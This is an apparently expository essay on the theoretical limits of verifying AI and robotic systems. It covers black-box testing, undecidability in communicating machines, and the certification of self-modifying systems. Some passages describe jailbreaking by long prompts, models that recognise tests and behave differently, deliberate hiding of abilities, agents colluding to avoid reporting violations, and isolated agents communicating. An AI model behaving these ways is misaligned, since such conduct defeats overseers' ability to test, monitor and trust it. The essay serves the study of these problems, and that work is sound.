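Vaandrager and Melse point out that a black-box tester usually cannot sensibly assume a small number of extra states. They instead assume that every state of the machine is at most a few inputs away from a state the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that two existing methods produce complete test suites under this assumption, which allows exponentially more states than the old one. The new assumption suits faults that lie close to normal operation. It does not make the lock any easier to find, because the lock's final state is ten inputs away, and black-box testing cannot confirm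 that the assumption is true.

Learning algorithms can reconstruct the machine from its answers, but they need some way to check whether the reconstruction is correct. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* notes that this check is commonly a set of conformance tests, so it depends on the same kind of assumption as testing the machine directly.

Testing a language model on every possible prompt is infeasible, even though its prompts have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

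### Does interaction go beyond algorithms?

In the 1990s the computer scientist Peter Wegner made the much stronger claim that no algorithm can capture the behaviour of an interactive system and that nobody can specify such a system completely. Wegner (1995), in *Tutorial Notes*, defines an interaction machine as a Turing machine that can also read new inputs while it runs. He regards such machines as a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute anything that a definite step-by-step procedure can. He presents his claim that they cannot be completely specified as an analogue of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

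In 1997 Wegner argued that an ordinary Turing machine has its whole input on the tape from the start, while an interactive machine's environment can always extend the stream of inputs in ways nobody foresaw. By this argument, even a machine that only repeats its inputs has richer behaviour than any Turing machine. Wegner compared such a machine to a person who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other board.

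In the chess example, the good moves come from the masters, which shows what is wrong with the argument. A robot's next action depends on its program, the finite history of its inputs and, if it picks actions at random, chance. If the program is an algorithm, a Turing machine given this history on its tape can compute the same action. Interaction therefore does not enable a robot to solve the halting problem unless something in its surroundings already solves it and supplies the answers.

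Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, set out what it would take to overturn the Church-Turing thesis. Someone would have to show that a new kind of machine can solve a problem that Turing machines cannot, and that it is possible to build one. They accept a tape without a fixed limit but reject machines that must complete infinitely many steps to give an answer. Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness*, argue against the thesis by pointing out that Turing proposed more powerful models, such as Turing machines with oracles. This does not meet the standard. As Cockshott and Michaelson had already noted, Turing said of the oracle that "it cannot be a machine".

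Wegner is right that nobody can list every possible stream of inputs, but this does not rule out verifying a safety property. Even if a robot can meet only two situations in each cycle, there are more infinite sequences of situations than finite texts to describe them. However, any violation of a safety property occurs after a finite history, and a proof by induction covers every finite history without anyone having to foresee the inputs.

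The claim about specification is also only partly true. The robot's program is a finite text that determines how the robot responds to every history, so it specifies the robot's behaviour completely. But nobody can write down everything that patients, visitors and other machines will do. With this in mind, Wegner advises describing the parts of the behaviour that matter to each kind of user and checking results while the system runs. This advice is sensible, and it does not depend on the claim that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

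### How a prompt can change a language model

Somebody has to build a combination lock into a robot. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that language models can have a similar weakness without anyone intending it, because they learn from both good and bad text. They treat a model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

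$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. A prompt $s$ changes the weights. If the bad source is more likely than the good one to produce $s$, the odds shift towards it:

$$\text{odds of } P_- \text{ after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the odds in favour of the bad source start at 1 to 1,000, and the bad source is twice as likely as the other to produce each message the user writes. The odds then double with every turn. After ten turns they are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1. A tester who has only short conversations with this model will rarely see anything wrong.

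For the theorem, every sentence has a behaviour score between $-1$ and $+1$. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad source has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each new sentence from the bad source makes it easier to tell apart from the good one. More precisely, the logarithm of $P_-/P_+$ grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt of

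$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. In the example, treating each turn as one sentence, $\beta$ is $\log 2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives about 19 turns.

The proof uses prompts sampled from the bad source. On these prompts, the logarithm of $P_-/P_+$ grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average, so at least one prompt of each length must have at least that much growth. If that prompt is long enough, the ratio outweighs the bad source's small starting weight, and the model behaves almost exactly like the bad source.

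Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer helps little. In the example, making the starting weight a thousand times smaller adds only ten turns, as does generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best one. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies shift the odds back toward good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more.

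Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". One limit is that the theorem requires a bad source that stays bad and stays distinguishable from the good one. Suppose a model opens one conversation in a thousand with an insult and is polite from then on. One can treat the conversations with insults as the bad source, but after the insult that source is polite too, and further sentences no longer distinguish the two. The theorem therefore does not show that any prompt would produce a second insult. Whether a particular model contains such a source is an empirical question. The theorem also assumes fixed weights, room for a long enough prompt and no separate filter that blocks the prompt or the reply.

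Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they substituted a copy trained to behave badly. When they fed the original model sentences written by the copy, its behaviour moved towards the copy's after about three sentences, close to the number predicted from their fitted values. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimate of $\beta$ was five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out once a prompt points towards it.

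This experiment supports the mechanism, but its prompts used sentences from a copy built to behave badly, which are unusually likely to work. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described in 2024, is better evidence from practice. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and models comply more often as the number of exchanges grows. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead examines how far any training method can improve a given model's score on a fixed measure of good behaviour.

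### Systems that recognise a test

A robot with a counter has to follow the rules until the test is over. A system that can tell whether it is being tested could instead follow them only when it detects a test, and then a longer test of the same kind would not reveal this.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing lava. Visible guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third takes a risky shortcut wherever guardrails are sparse. All three pass the test, and only the third behaves as if it had a strategy.

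Santos-Grueiro proves that if two policies act alike in every history that a test can produce, no analysis of the results can tell them apart, even if they differ elsewhere. This is essentially Moore's observation extended to systems that act partly at random, and most of the work is done by the assumption that two such policies exist. A second result is more informative. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of responses under test and in deployment, and let $I$ be the amount of information that the system's observations give it about which of the two it is in. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

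$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the system can always tell tests from deployment, $I$ is about 0.69 nats and the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Making tests more realistic therefore reduces how much behaviour can change between test and deployment, but it does not ensure that the tests include every rare situation.

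There is good evidence that language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one of each, the best probes identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. The paper also cites reports of test recognition in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

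*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of clue that models use to recognize tests: formatting, such as multiple-choice questions, memories of known benchmarks, and reasoning about the purpose of a prompt. According to the paper, the main clue shifts from format to context as models grow. Rewriting a test to look like an everyday message may therefore be less effective at hiding it from larger models.

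The second of these papers compares school mathematics problems with real conversations, among other material, so a classifier could tell them apart by topic without detecting anything about testing. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) avoids one source of confusion by using the same 400 items both to probe models internally and to ask them directly whether they are being tested. But a model that can distinguish tests from real use need not act on the difference. Santos-Grueiro shows that a model can learn to act on it through ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, learned to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This proves that such models are possible, but it doesn't show how often normal training produces them.

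Recognition also undermines tests that are supposed to show what a system cannot do. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, points out that a system that can tell two inputs apart can appear unable to by giving both the same answer, whereas a system that cannot tell them apart can answer them differently only by chance. Behavioural tests can therefore establish that a system draws a distinction, but establishing that it does not requires the system's cooperation. A perfect imitation of a weaker model is undetectable from behaviour alone, however hard testers try to bring out the hidden ability, although real imitations may be imperfect enough to detect.

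A system may also fail in deployment because its surroundings differ from the test, without recognising anything. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose a dangerous condition has probability $\varepsilon$ in each test and at least $\delta$ in each use, and let $L$ be the additional harm when it occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. After $m$ random tests, the chance of never having met the condition is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Srivastava proves that every method of estimating the harm in use has an average error of at least

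$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for either the dangerous system or a safe one that behaves identically in all other conditions. If the condition arises in one test in 10,000 but in half of all uses, and $L=1$, then after 1,000 tests the error is at least 0.11. The tester can reduce it by running more tests, or by finding out where the owner lives.

### What a passed test implies, and what the program adds

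If a deterministic system passes a test, it will respond the same way whenever it receives the same inputs from the same starting state. Without further assumptions, the pass does not rule out any behaviour on an untested input history. If the number of states has a known limit, however, a complete test suite can establish how the system responds to every input sequence. If the test conditions are a random sample of the conditions of use, statistical methods can put a probable upper limit on the failure rate.

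Reading the program can give a tester information that a black-box test does not. The combination lock that would take 4,500 years to open from outside is, in the program, a table with a few extra rows, and a search tool that follows the transitions between states finds the forbidden action almost immediately. The counter is just as easy to see. Even when there are too many states to search, the tester may be able to tell from the program that a robot stores nothing between deliveries, which justifies assuming a limit on its memory.

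Srivastava describes a more elaborate lock that uses cryptography. Its input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the dangerous behaviour appears when $f(\pi)=x$, where $f$ is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone with a secret key can find a suitable $\pi$ for any $x$, while a black-box tester can only guess. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the tester can compute $f$. A tester who can read $f$ in the program can pick any $\pi$, calculate $f(\pi)$ and enter both to trigger the dangerous behaviour.

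A digital signature makes a stronger lock, because the program contains the key for checking signatures but not the key for making them. A tester who reads the program still cannot open the lock, but can see that a valid signature would release the forbidden behaviour, and can reject the robot for that reason.

These advantages depend on understanding the program, and a trained network's weights are much harder to read than a table of states. Srivastava shows that a tester can estimate the harm in use with a probe that detects the dangerous condition inside a model, even imperfectly. But the method also needs a random sample of inputs from deployment, and a tester who has one could run the system on it and average the harm directly. Direct averaging takes about 740 runs to get within 0.05 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, whereas Srivastava's formula requires about 39,000 samples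 even with a perfect probe. Probes are more useful when they reveal something that the outputs do not, such as a sign that the model has detected a test. However, Mahran proves that a probe cannot establish that a distinction is absent if the probe does not distinguish the two internal states.

Testers with access to a model's weights can also run experiments that users cannot. Mahran discusses findings that adding random noise to the weights can reveal concealed abilities, presumably because the noise disrupts the concealment more than the abilities.

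No verification method works for every system, even when the verifier has complete access. Rice's theorem, its counterpart for robots, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem about finite trials all assume that the verifier has the program. For a particular robot, though, inspecting the program may rule out a counter, lock or test detector, which no number of successful deliveries can do.

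## Several systems interacting with one another

Inspecting a robot's program can reveal much about that robot, but a hospital's robots also exchange messages with lifts, medicine cabinets and each other. Even if engineers verify each machine separately, the combined system can still fail.

Brand and Zafiropulo give a small example in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (1983). A user and a server, which could be a delivery robot and a medicine cabinet, have three states each. The user sends a request and waits for the reply "done". If the server detects a fault in itself, it sends an alarm and waits for an acknowledgement. If the user sends a request just as the server sends an alarm, the user does not acknowledge the alarm because it is waiting for "done", and the server does not act on the request because it is waiting for an acknowledgement. Both then wait forever, which is called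 a deadlock.

Each machine would continue if the message it expects arrived, so the deadlock comes from how the two interact. An algorithm can easily find it by searching every combination of states and messages. There are at most 81, because each channel holds at most one message at a time. If messages can accumulate without limit, no algorithm can detect deadlocks in general.

### How a queue can serve as a tape

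Brand and Zafiropulo studied finite-state machines that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length, which never lose or reorder messages. A single machine is easy to analyse because an algorithm can go through all its states. But once two machines have a queue in each direction, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they can deadlock, whether a given message can arrive while the receiving machine is in a given state, or whether the queues stay below some fixed length.

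This is because the queues can store the tape of a Turing machine. *Concurrency Theory* (2018), a set of lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute, describes how. We will call the two machines the worker and the echo.

1. Each message represents one cell of the tape. The message for the cell under the Turing machine's head also records the Turing machine's current state. Special messages mark the two ends of the tape.
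2. The echo sends every message it receives straight back.
3. The worker holds three neighbouring cells in its own memory at a time and normally passes them on unchanged. When the head's cell comes round, the worker carries out one step of the Turing machine and changes the cells accordingly.
4. If the head moves past the end of the tape, the worker inserts an extra message.

For example, suppose the tape reads 1, 0, 1 and the head is on the 0 in state $q$. The queue then contains

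$$\text{start},\; 1,\; (q,0),\; 1,\; \text{end}$$

If the Turing machine's table tells it to move right and switch to state $r$, the worker changes this to

$$\text{start},\; 1,\; 0,\; (r,1),\; \text{end}$$

Each time the whole tape passes through the worker, the Turing machine advances by one step. Neither robot stores more than a few symbols, because the memory is in the messages between them. In *The Queue Automaton Revisited*, Baeten and Luttik note that even one finite machine with one queue is as powerful as a Turing machine if it can send messages to itself.

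Now suppose the worker drives into the marked zone if the Turing machine halts. The pair obeys the zone rule exactly when the Turing machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such pair whether it obeys the rule. A certifier could easily judge the worker alone, which fails because some sequences of messages lead it into the zone. The pair is harder to judge because the result depends only on the messages that the worker will actually receive from the echo.

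Brand and Zafiropulo acknowledge that real queues have a maximum length, but argue that the maximum may be too large to be useful in practice and that the same protocol has to work over channels of different capacities. A single queue with room for 100 messages, each of one of ten kinds, can have about $10^{100}$ different contents.

### Which limits on channels help

Whether verification is impossible depends on fairly precise features of the channels. In *Weakly synchronous systems with three machines are Turing powerful* (2023), Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues review many known cases and settle a new one. The table combines some of these cases with Brand and Zafiropulo's results. For each way of connecting finite-state machines, it shows whether an algorithm can always decide if the machines can reach a given combination of states.

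| Channels | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Two machines, unlimited queue in each direction | No |
| Any number of machines, every queue has a fixed maximum length | Yes |
| Two machines, only one queue unlimited | Yes |
| Three machines, only one queue unlimited | No |
| Sender and receiver act at the same moment | Yes |
| Unlimited storage, but messages can arrive in any order | Yes |
| Unlimited queues that can lose any message | Yes |

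The third machine makes a difference because it gives the other two a second route for messages, one that avoids the unlimited queue. If messages can overtake each other, only the number of each kind matters, so the queue cannot serve as a tape.

Unreliable channels are easier to analyse for a similar reason, because a tape that may lose cells cannot support an exact computation. A certifier can use this even when the real channels are reliable, by analysing the machines as if messages could be lost. Unreliable channels may happen to lose nothing, so every run with reliable channels is also a possible run with unreliable ones. Machines that obey a safety property when messages can be lost therefore also obey it when none are. The method is sound but incomplete, because it also rejects pairs of machines that would violate the property only after losing a message.

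Restricting the order of communication does not always make the problem decidable. Di Giusto and colleagues consider machines that work in phases, sending all their messages for the phase before receiving any. Researchers already knew that, with a separate queue for each sender and receiver, the problem is decidable for two machines and undecidable for four. Di Giusto and colleagues proved that it is also undecidable for three.

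The simplest remedy is for the designer to impose a maximum queue length. A certifier cannot rely on an algorithm to find out whether a given design already has one, because that question is itself undecidable. Making senders wait when a queue is full can also create new deadlocks, so the certifier has to analyse the system with the limit in place.

### Any number of participants

A hospital that has verified a fleet of three robots may later buy a fourth, so it may want a proof that covers fleets of any size. For any fixed number of finite-state robots with limited queues, an algorithm can in principle search all the combined states. But Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for every number of participants, even if each participant is a finite-state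 machine.

In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues outline the proof researchers now typically use for such results. The proof uses a counter machine, which has two whole-number counters and a program that can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, so the halting problem for counter machines is undecidable.

A fleet of $n+1$ robots can simulate $n$ steps of a counter machine. One robot acts as the controller and tracks the current place in the program. The other $n$ store the counters, for example by each holding up to one mark per counter, with a counter's value being the number of robots that hold its mark. This is enough storage because $n$ steps cannot raise a counter above $n$. If the controller drives into the zone when the counter machine halts, fleets of every size are safe exactly when the machine never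 halts. If the machine halts after 10,000 steps, a fleet of 500 may run out of storage first and never break the rule, so a faultless record with 500 robots does not show that 10,000 would be safe.

Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024) explain in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* that Apt and Kozen's proof depends on the participants having separate identities and on their communication having a suitable structure. If all robots run the same program and communicate in a restricted way, verifying fleets up to a certain size, called the cut-off, is sometimes enough to verify all larger ones.

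Suppose the robots form a ring and pass round a single token, and only the robot with the token may enter a narrow corridor. Bloem and colleagues report cut-offs between 2 and 5 for such rings, depending on the requirement but not on the robots' program. The token must carry no information, because the general problem is undecidable again if it can carry a value. Another cut-off applies to robots that communicate only by checking whether some other robot is in a certain state. If their program has $Q$ states, it is enough to verify fleets of up to $Q+2$ robots.

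Decidability also depends on the type of property. When identical robots broadcast messages to the whole fleet, safety properties are decidable for all fleet sizes, but liveness properties are not. When robots communicate only in pairs, with the sender waiting until a receiver is ready, both are decidable.

A safety property can be decidable but impractical to check. For the broadcast systems that Guillou and colleagues study, the computation needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. They show that if programs never put a robot in a state where it can both send and receive, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether any robot in a fleet of any size could reach a given forbidden state.

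### When the right action depends on another program

A robot may also need to judge another system before it can decide what to do. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a railway that is installing automatic control software for its points. The engineer who wrote the software has a history of sabotage. She hands over the full source code, and a robot has to decide whether to keep her in custody. If no input makes the software send a train onto a track where people are working, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. Otherwise it must hold her.

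One of the two choices is right, the robot has all the information it needs, and everything is deterministic. Even so, no algorithm makes the right choice for every program the engineer could have written. This holds even if she truthfully promises that the software always finishes quickly, within $c\cdot n+c$ steps on an input of $n$ bits. To prove it, take any program $B$ and input $y$, and write control software that works as follows:

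1. It receives an input of $n$ bits and simulates $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps.
2. If $B$ has halted by then, it sends the train onto the closed track.
3. Otherwise it stops without doing so.

Each run is short, but some input leads to an accident exactly when $B$ halts on $y$. An algorithm that always chose correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

The robot can always detect sabotage eventually by trying every input in turn, but it cannot always confirm innocence, so its mistakes need not endanger the workers. A robot that holds the engineer until it finds a proof that the software is safe will never let her install dangerous software, but it will detain some innocent engineers forever. Much of the dilemma comes from tying her freedom to the software's approval. A railway could release her and leave the software uninstalled until she supplied a proof. Similarly, Englert and colleagues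 recommend requiring the producers of any AI system to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification.

Englert and colleagues also conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a morally acceptable choice exists. This follows in their military example, where a weapon must use force if and only if another machine's program is malicious. It does not follow for a machine that may refrain from acting when it cannot tell whether the program is malicious. They foresee governments misusing their theorem to excuse violations by autonomous weapons as provably unavoidable.

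### Systems that adapt to each other

Predicting another agent can be difficult even without undecidability, when that agent is learning to predict you. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, study games that two players repeat forever. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff before the game begins, and each player knows only the amounts added to their own payoffs.

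The argument is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round. A perfectly rational player chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. The random amounts make an exact tie extremely unlikely, so in practice each player's next move is certain. If both have learned to predict each other well, A expects B's move and matches it, while B expects A's move and avoids it. They cannot both succeed, so at least one of them must keep making substantial prediction errors.

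The theorem assumes that players are perfectly rational, are uncertain about each other's payoffs, and learn only from observed actions. It holds only for certain games. In 2003, Foster and Young showed that players who are only nearly rational can learn to predict each other well most of the time.

Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras (2022) reach a result about computation in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*. They consider games with a fixed table of payoffs and a learning rule called the replicator dynamic. If $x_i$ is the probability of action $i$, $u_i$ its current expected payoff and $\bar u$ the average payoff over all the player's actions, then

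$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

Under one learning rule, actions that do better than average become more common and the others become rarer. Andrade and colleagues prove that this rule can simulate any Turing machine, given suitable payoffs. So no algorithm can decide, for every game and starting point, whether learning will ever reach a given set of behaviours. Nor can any algorithm decide in general whether learning will settle into an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

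The result assumes continuous time and exact real numbers. All probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the infinitely many possible configurations of a Turing machine must lie ever closer together, and rounding or noise would eventually make some of them indistinguishable. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to robots with ordinary digital memory, but it shows that a simple, fully specified learning rule does not guarantee predictable behaviour when several agents use it together.

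### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

If agents can read each other's programs, interaction can sometimes make their behaviour easier to establish. Open-source game theory studies this case, often with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

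A program called DupocBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

It is less obvious what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies do cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, and let $\Box_k\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. The program's definition gives

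$$\Box_k\varphi \to \varphi$$

since finding such a proof makes DupocBot cooperate. The proof system can prove this implication just by examining the code. Löb's theorem turns such an implication into a proof of $\varphi$, but it leaves open how long the proof is, and one longer than $k$ symbols would be useless here. A bounded version of the theorem guarantees a proof within the limit when $k$ is large, so each copy finds it and cooperates.

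The two-robot diagonal argument produced a contradiction because the robot did the opposite of the verdict about itself. DupocBot's self-reference does not lead to one because DupocBot does what the proof shows it will do.

Proof-based cooperation can still fail between programs that look compatible. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof about them into another proof of the same length, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot does cooperate, but there is no proof of this within DupocBot's limit. Duclaux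 and colleagues checked this result and their others in Lean. For some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an open problem about the lengths of proofs.

These results require full access to the other program, a sound proof system and a search through all proofs up to the limit. That search is finite but far too long to carry out in practice. Two language models reading each other's weights are far from meeting these conditions. If programs have only partial information about each other, cooperation can fail. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its action without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. The same problem arises when a program sees its partner's behaviour only on test inputs.

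Cooperation between agents is not always good for the people who rely on them. If a hospital uses one robot to report another's violations, the two could cooperate by agreeing to stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues used the replicator dynamic to simulate populations of eight programs that could read each other's code. Every population that started from a random mix reached full cooperation. Such dynamics can be predictable in a particular game, even though no algorithm can predict them in all games. Greater transparency increased cooperation in these experiments, so limiting what agents can find out about each other may make collusion harder.

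### What a component's certificate covers

Some certificates remain valid when machines are combined. If a robot never enters the zone, whatever messages it receives, it will not enter the zone in any fleet. A hospital can therefore certify its robots one by one for requirements about each robot's own actions, provided that each proof covers all possible inputs.

This approach is too strict for the worker, which is safe with some partners but not others. A certifier could approve it on the condition that its partner never sends certain messages, but someone then has to verify the partner, whose behaviour may depend on the worker in turn. For safety properties, such circular conditions can be sound. If each robot meets its requirement at every step as long as the other has met its own at all earlier steps, neither can be the first to violate its requirement, so neither ever does. The same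 reasoning fails for liveness properties. If each robot is required to move once the other has moved, both can meet the requirement by standing still forever.

Certifying each system separately also cannot establish requirements about the whole group, such as the absence of deadlock, unless someone proves how the systems work together. For finite-state machines that communicate through unlimited queues, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the group meets such requirements, even with a complete and correct description of each machine. A regulator can require limited queues or another restriction that makes the question decidable.

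Any such analysis covers only the communication channels in its model. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated. Robots can also pass messages through a shared file or by where they park, and a proof that omits such a channel does not apply to robots that use it.

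## Systems that keep learning or rewrite themselves

A certificate describes the system that the certifier examined. If a hospital delivery robot learns from its trips, or somebody replaces part of its software, it may behave differently next month from the version that passed. Whether the certificate still applies depends on whether it covered how the robot changes or only the version examined.

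### Four kinds of change

A language model's behaviour changes during a conversation because each reply depends on the text so far, even though the weights stay fixed. Many agents also keep notes in files and read them in later sessions. Some systems continue training after deployment, which changes their weights. An agent with access to its own source code can also rewrite that code.

| Kind of change | What changes | When a proof about today's version still applies |
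|---|---|---|
| Learning within a conversation | The text the model has read | If the proof covers every possible conversation |
| Stored memory | Notes and files | If it covers everything the memory could contain |
| Updated weights | The numbers inside the network | If it covers all weights that further training could produce |
| Rewritten code | The program | If it covers all programs that rewriting could produce |

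The difference between the last two rows and the first two is partly a matter of description. A robot that rewrites its own code can be described as a short, unchanging loop that reads the current version of the code from memory, runs it for one cycle and starts again. Since a system includes its memory, this robot is a single system with a fixed program, and its runs include everything it does after each rewrite. The undecidability theorem for robots therefore already applies to it. Self-modification greatly increases the number of things a robot might do, but it is not a separate source of undecidability.

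Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also point out that copies of a learning robot may have different experiences and come to respond differently to the same situation. If a hospital buys two identical robots and sends one to the maternity ward and the other to the emergency department, after a month it may learn little about the second by testing the first.

Their proofs assume that robots do not learn. They argue that this assumption does not weaken the results, because the results also hold for robots that can learn but do not, and for copies that have reached the same phase of learning. This is right for undecidability, since adding learning robots to a class cannot make the whole class easier to judge. But the proof about a robot that meets its double works only if the two copies would still send the same message, so it does not apply to copies that have diverged.

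### Predicting whether a property survives

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as an operator $\Phi$, a computable function that takes any program $x$ and returns the program $\Phi(x)$ that replaces it. The robot then passes through the versions $x$, $\Phi(x)$, $\Phi(\Phi(x))$ and so on. The theorem concerns a property $P$ and makes three assumptions:

1. Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
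2. A program that never produces any output violates $P$, and so does its successor.
3. Some program $q$ satisfies $P$, but its successor violates it.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether the verdict stays the same after the next step, meaning that $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ both satisfy $P$ or both violate it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same verdict. By the first assumption, whether $x$ has this property depends only on how $x$ behaves, so Rice's theorem applies if the property is non-trivial. It is non-trivial because the silent program has it and $q$ lacks it.

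The proof is correct, but its first assumption excludes most machine learning, because two networks with different weights can give the same outputs and the same training step may change them differently. The second assumption excludes the zone rule, which a silent robot obeys. The proof would still work without this second assumption, since it needs only one program whose verdict survives and one whose verdict does not.

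Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even if the present version is known to be safe. This does not follow, and the paper's example contradicts it. In the example, $P$ requires a program to answer every input, and $\Phi$ deletes the answers to all inputs except 0. Anyone who knows that the present version satisfies $P$ can predict that the next one will not. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can determine whether the *present* version satisfies $P$.

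A different operator does support the stronger conclusion. Suppose each new version answers question $n$ as the old version answered question $n+1$, and $P$ requires the answer "stay out" to question 0. A certifier may know that the present version complies, but the next version complies only if the present one answers "stay out" to question 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. So for some operators, no general method can predict whether the next version will comply, even when the present version is known to comply.

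### Must a certified system stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita derives a dichotomy between safety and generality from this theorem. The paper argues that an algorithm can certify that a property will persist only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

A robot that adds one word to its greeting every night is a simple counterexample to the dichotomy. Its behaviour never stops changing, but if the nightly update can change only the greeting, a proof that the robot stays out of the zone remains valid forever. The argument for the dichotomy is invalid because "no algorithm works for this sequence of programs" does not follow from "no algorithm works for all programs".

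Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply if designers restrict the operator to a small set of permitted changes, which would limit the system's capacity for self-improvement. But a system can also keep its certificate while remaining free to install programs of any kind, so one cannot defend the dichotomy just by saying that a robot that can change only its greeting is not general. For example, suppose a robot has a planner, which chooses its actions, and a gate, which controls updates to the planner.

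1. Anyone, including the robot itself, may propose a new planner together with a proof.
2. The gate checks whether this is a valid proof, in a fixed formal system $F$, that the robot will obey the zone rule with the new planner and that the planner cannot alter the gate.
3. If the proof is valid, the gate installs the new planner. Otherwise the old one stays.

If the first planner is safe and $F$ proves only true statements, every later planner is safe. The proof is the usual induction, over versions instead of actions. The hospital can certify the robot just once, even though nobody knows what its planner will look like in ten years.

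Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar design, in which the system halts after each change until a verifier approves the new version, and objects that these repeated checks are not guaranteed to succeed in general. That is true, but here a failed check only means that the robot keeps its old planner. The robot can also keep using the old planner during the check, so it never acts under an unapproved version.

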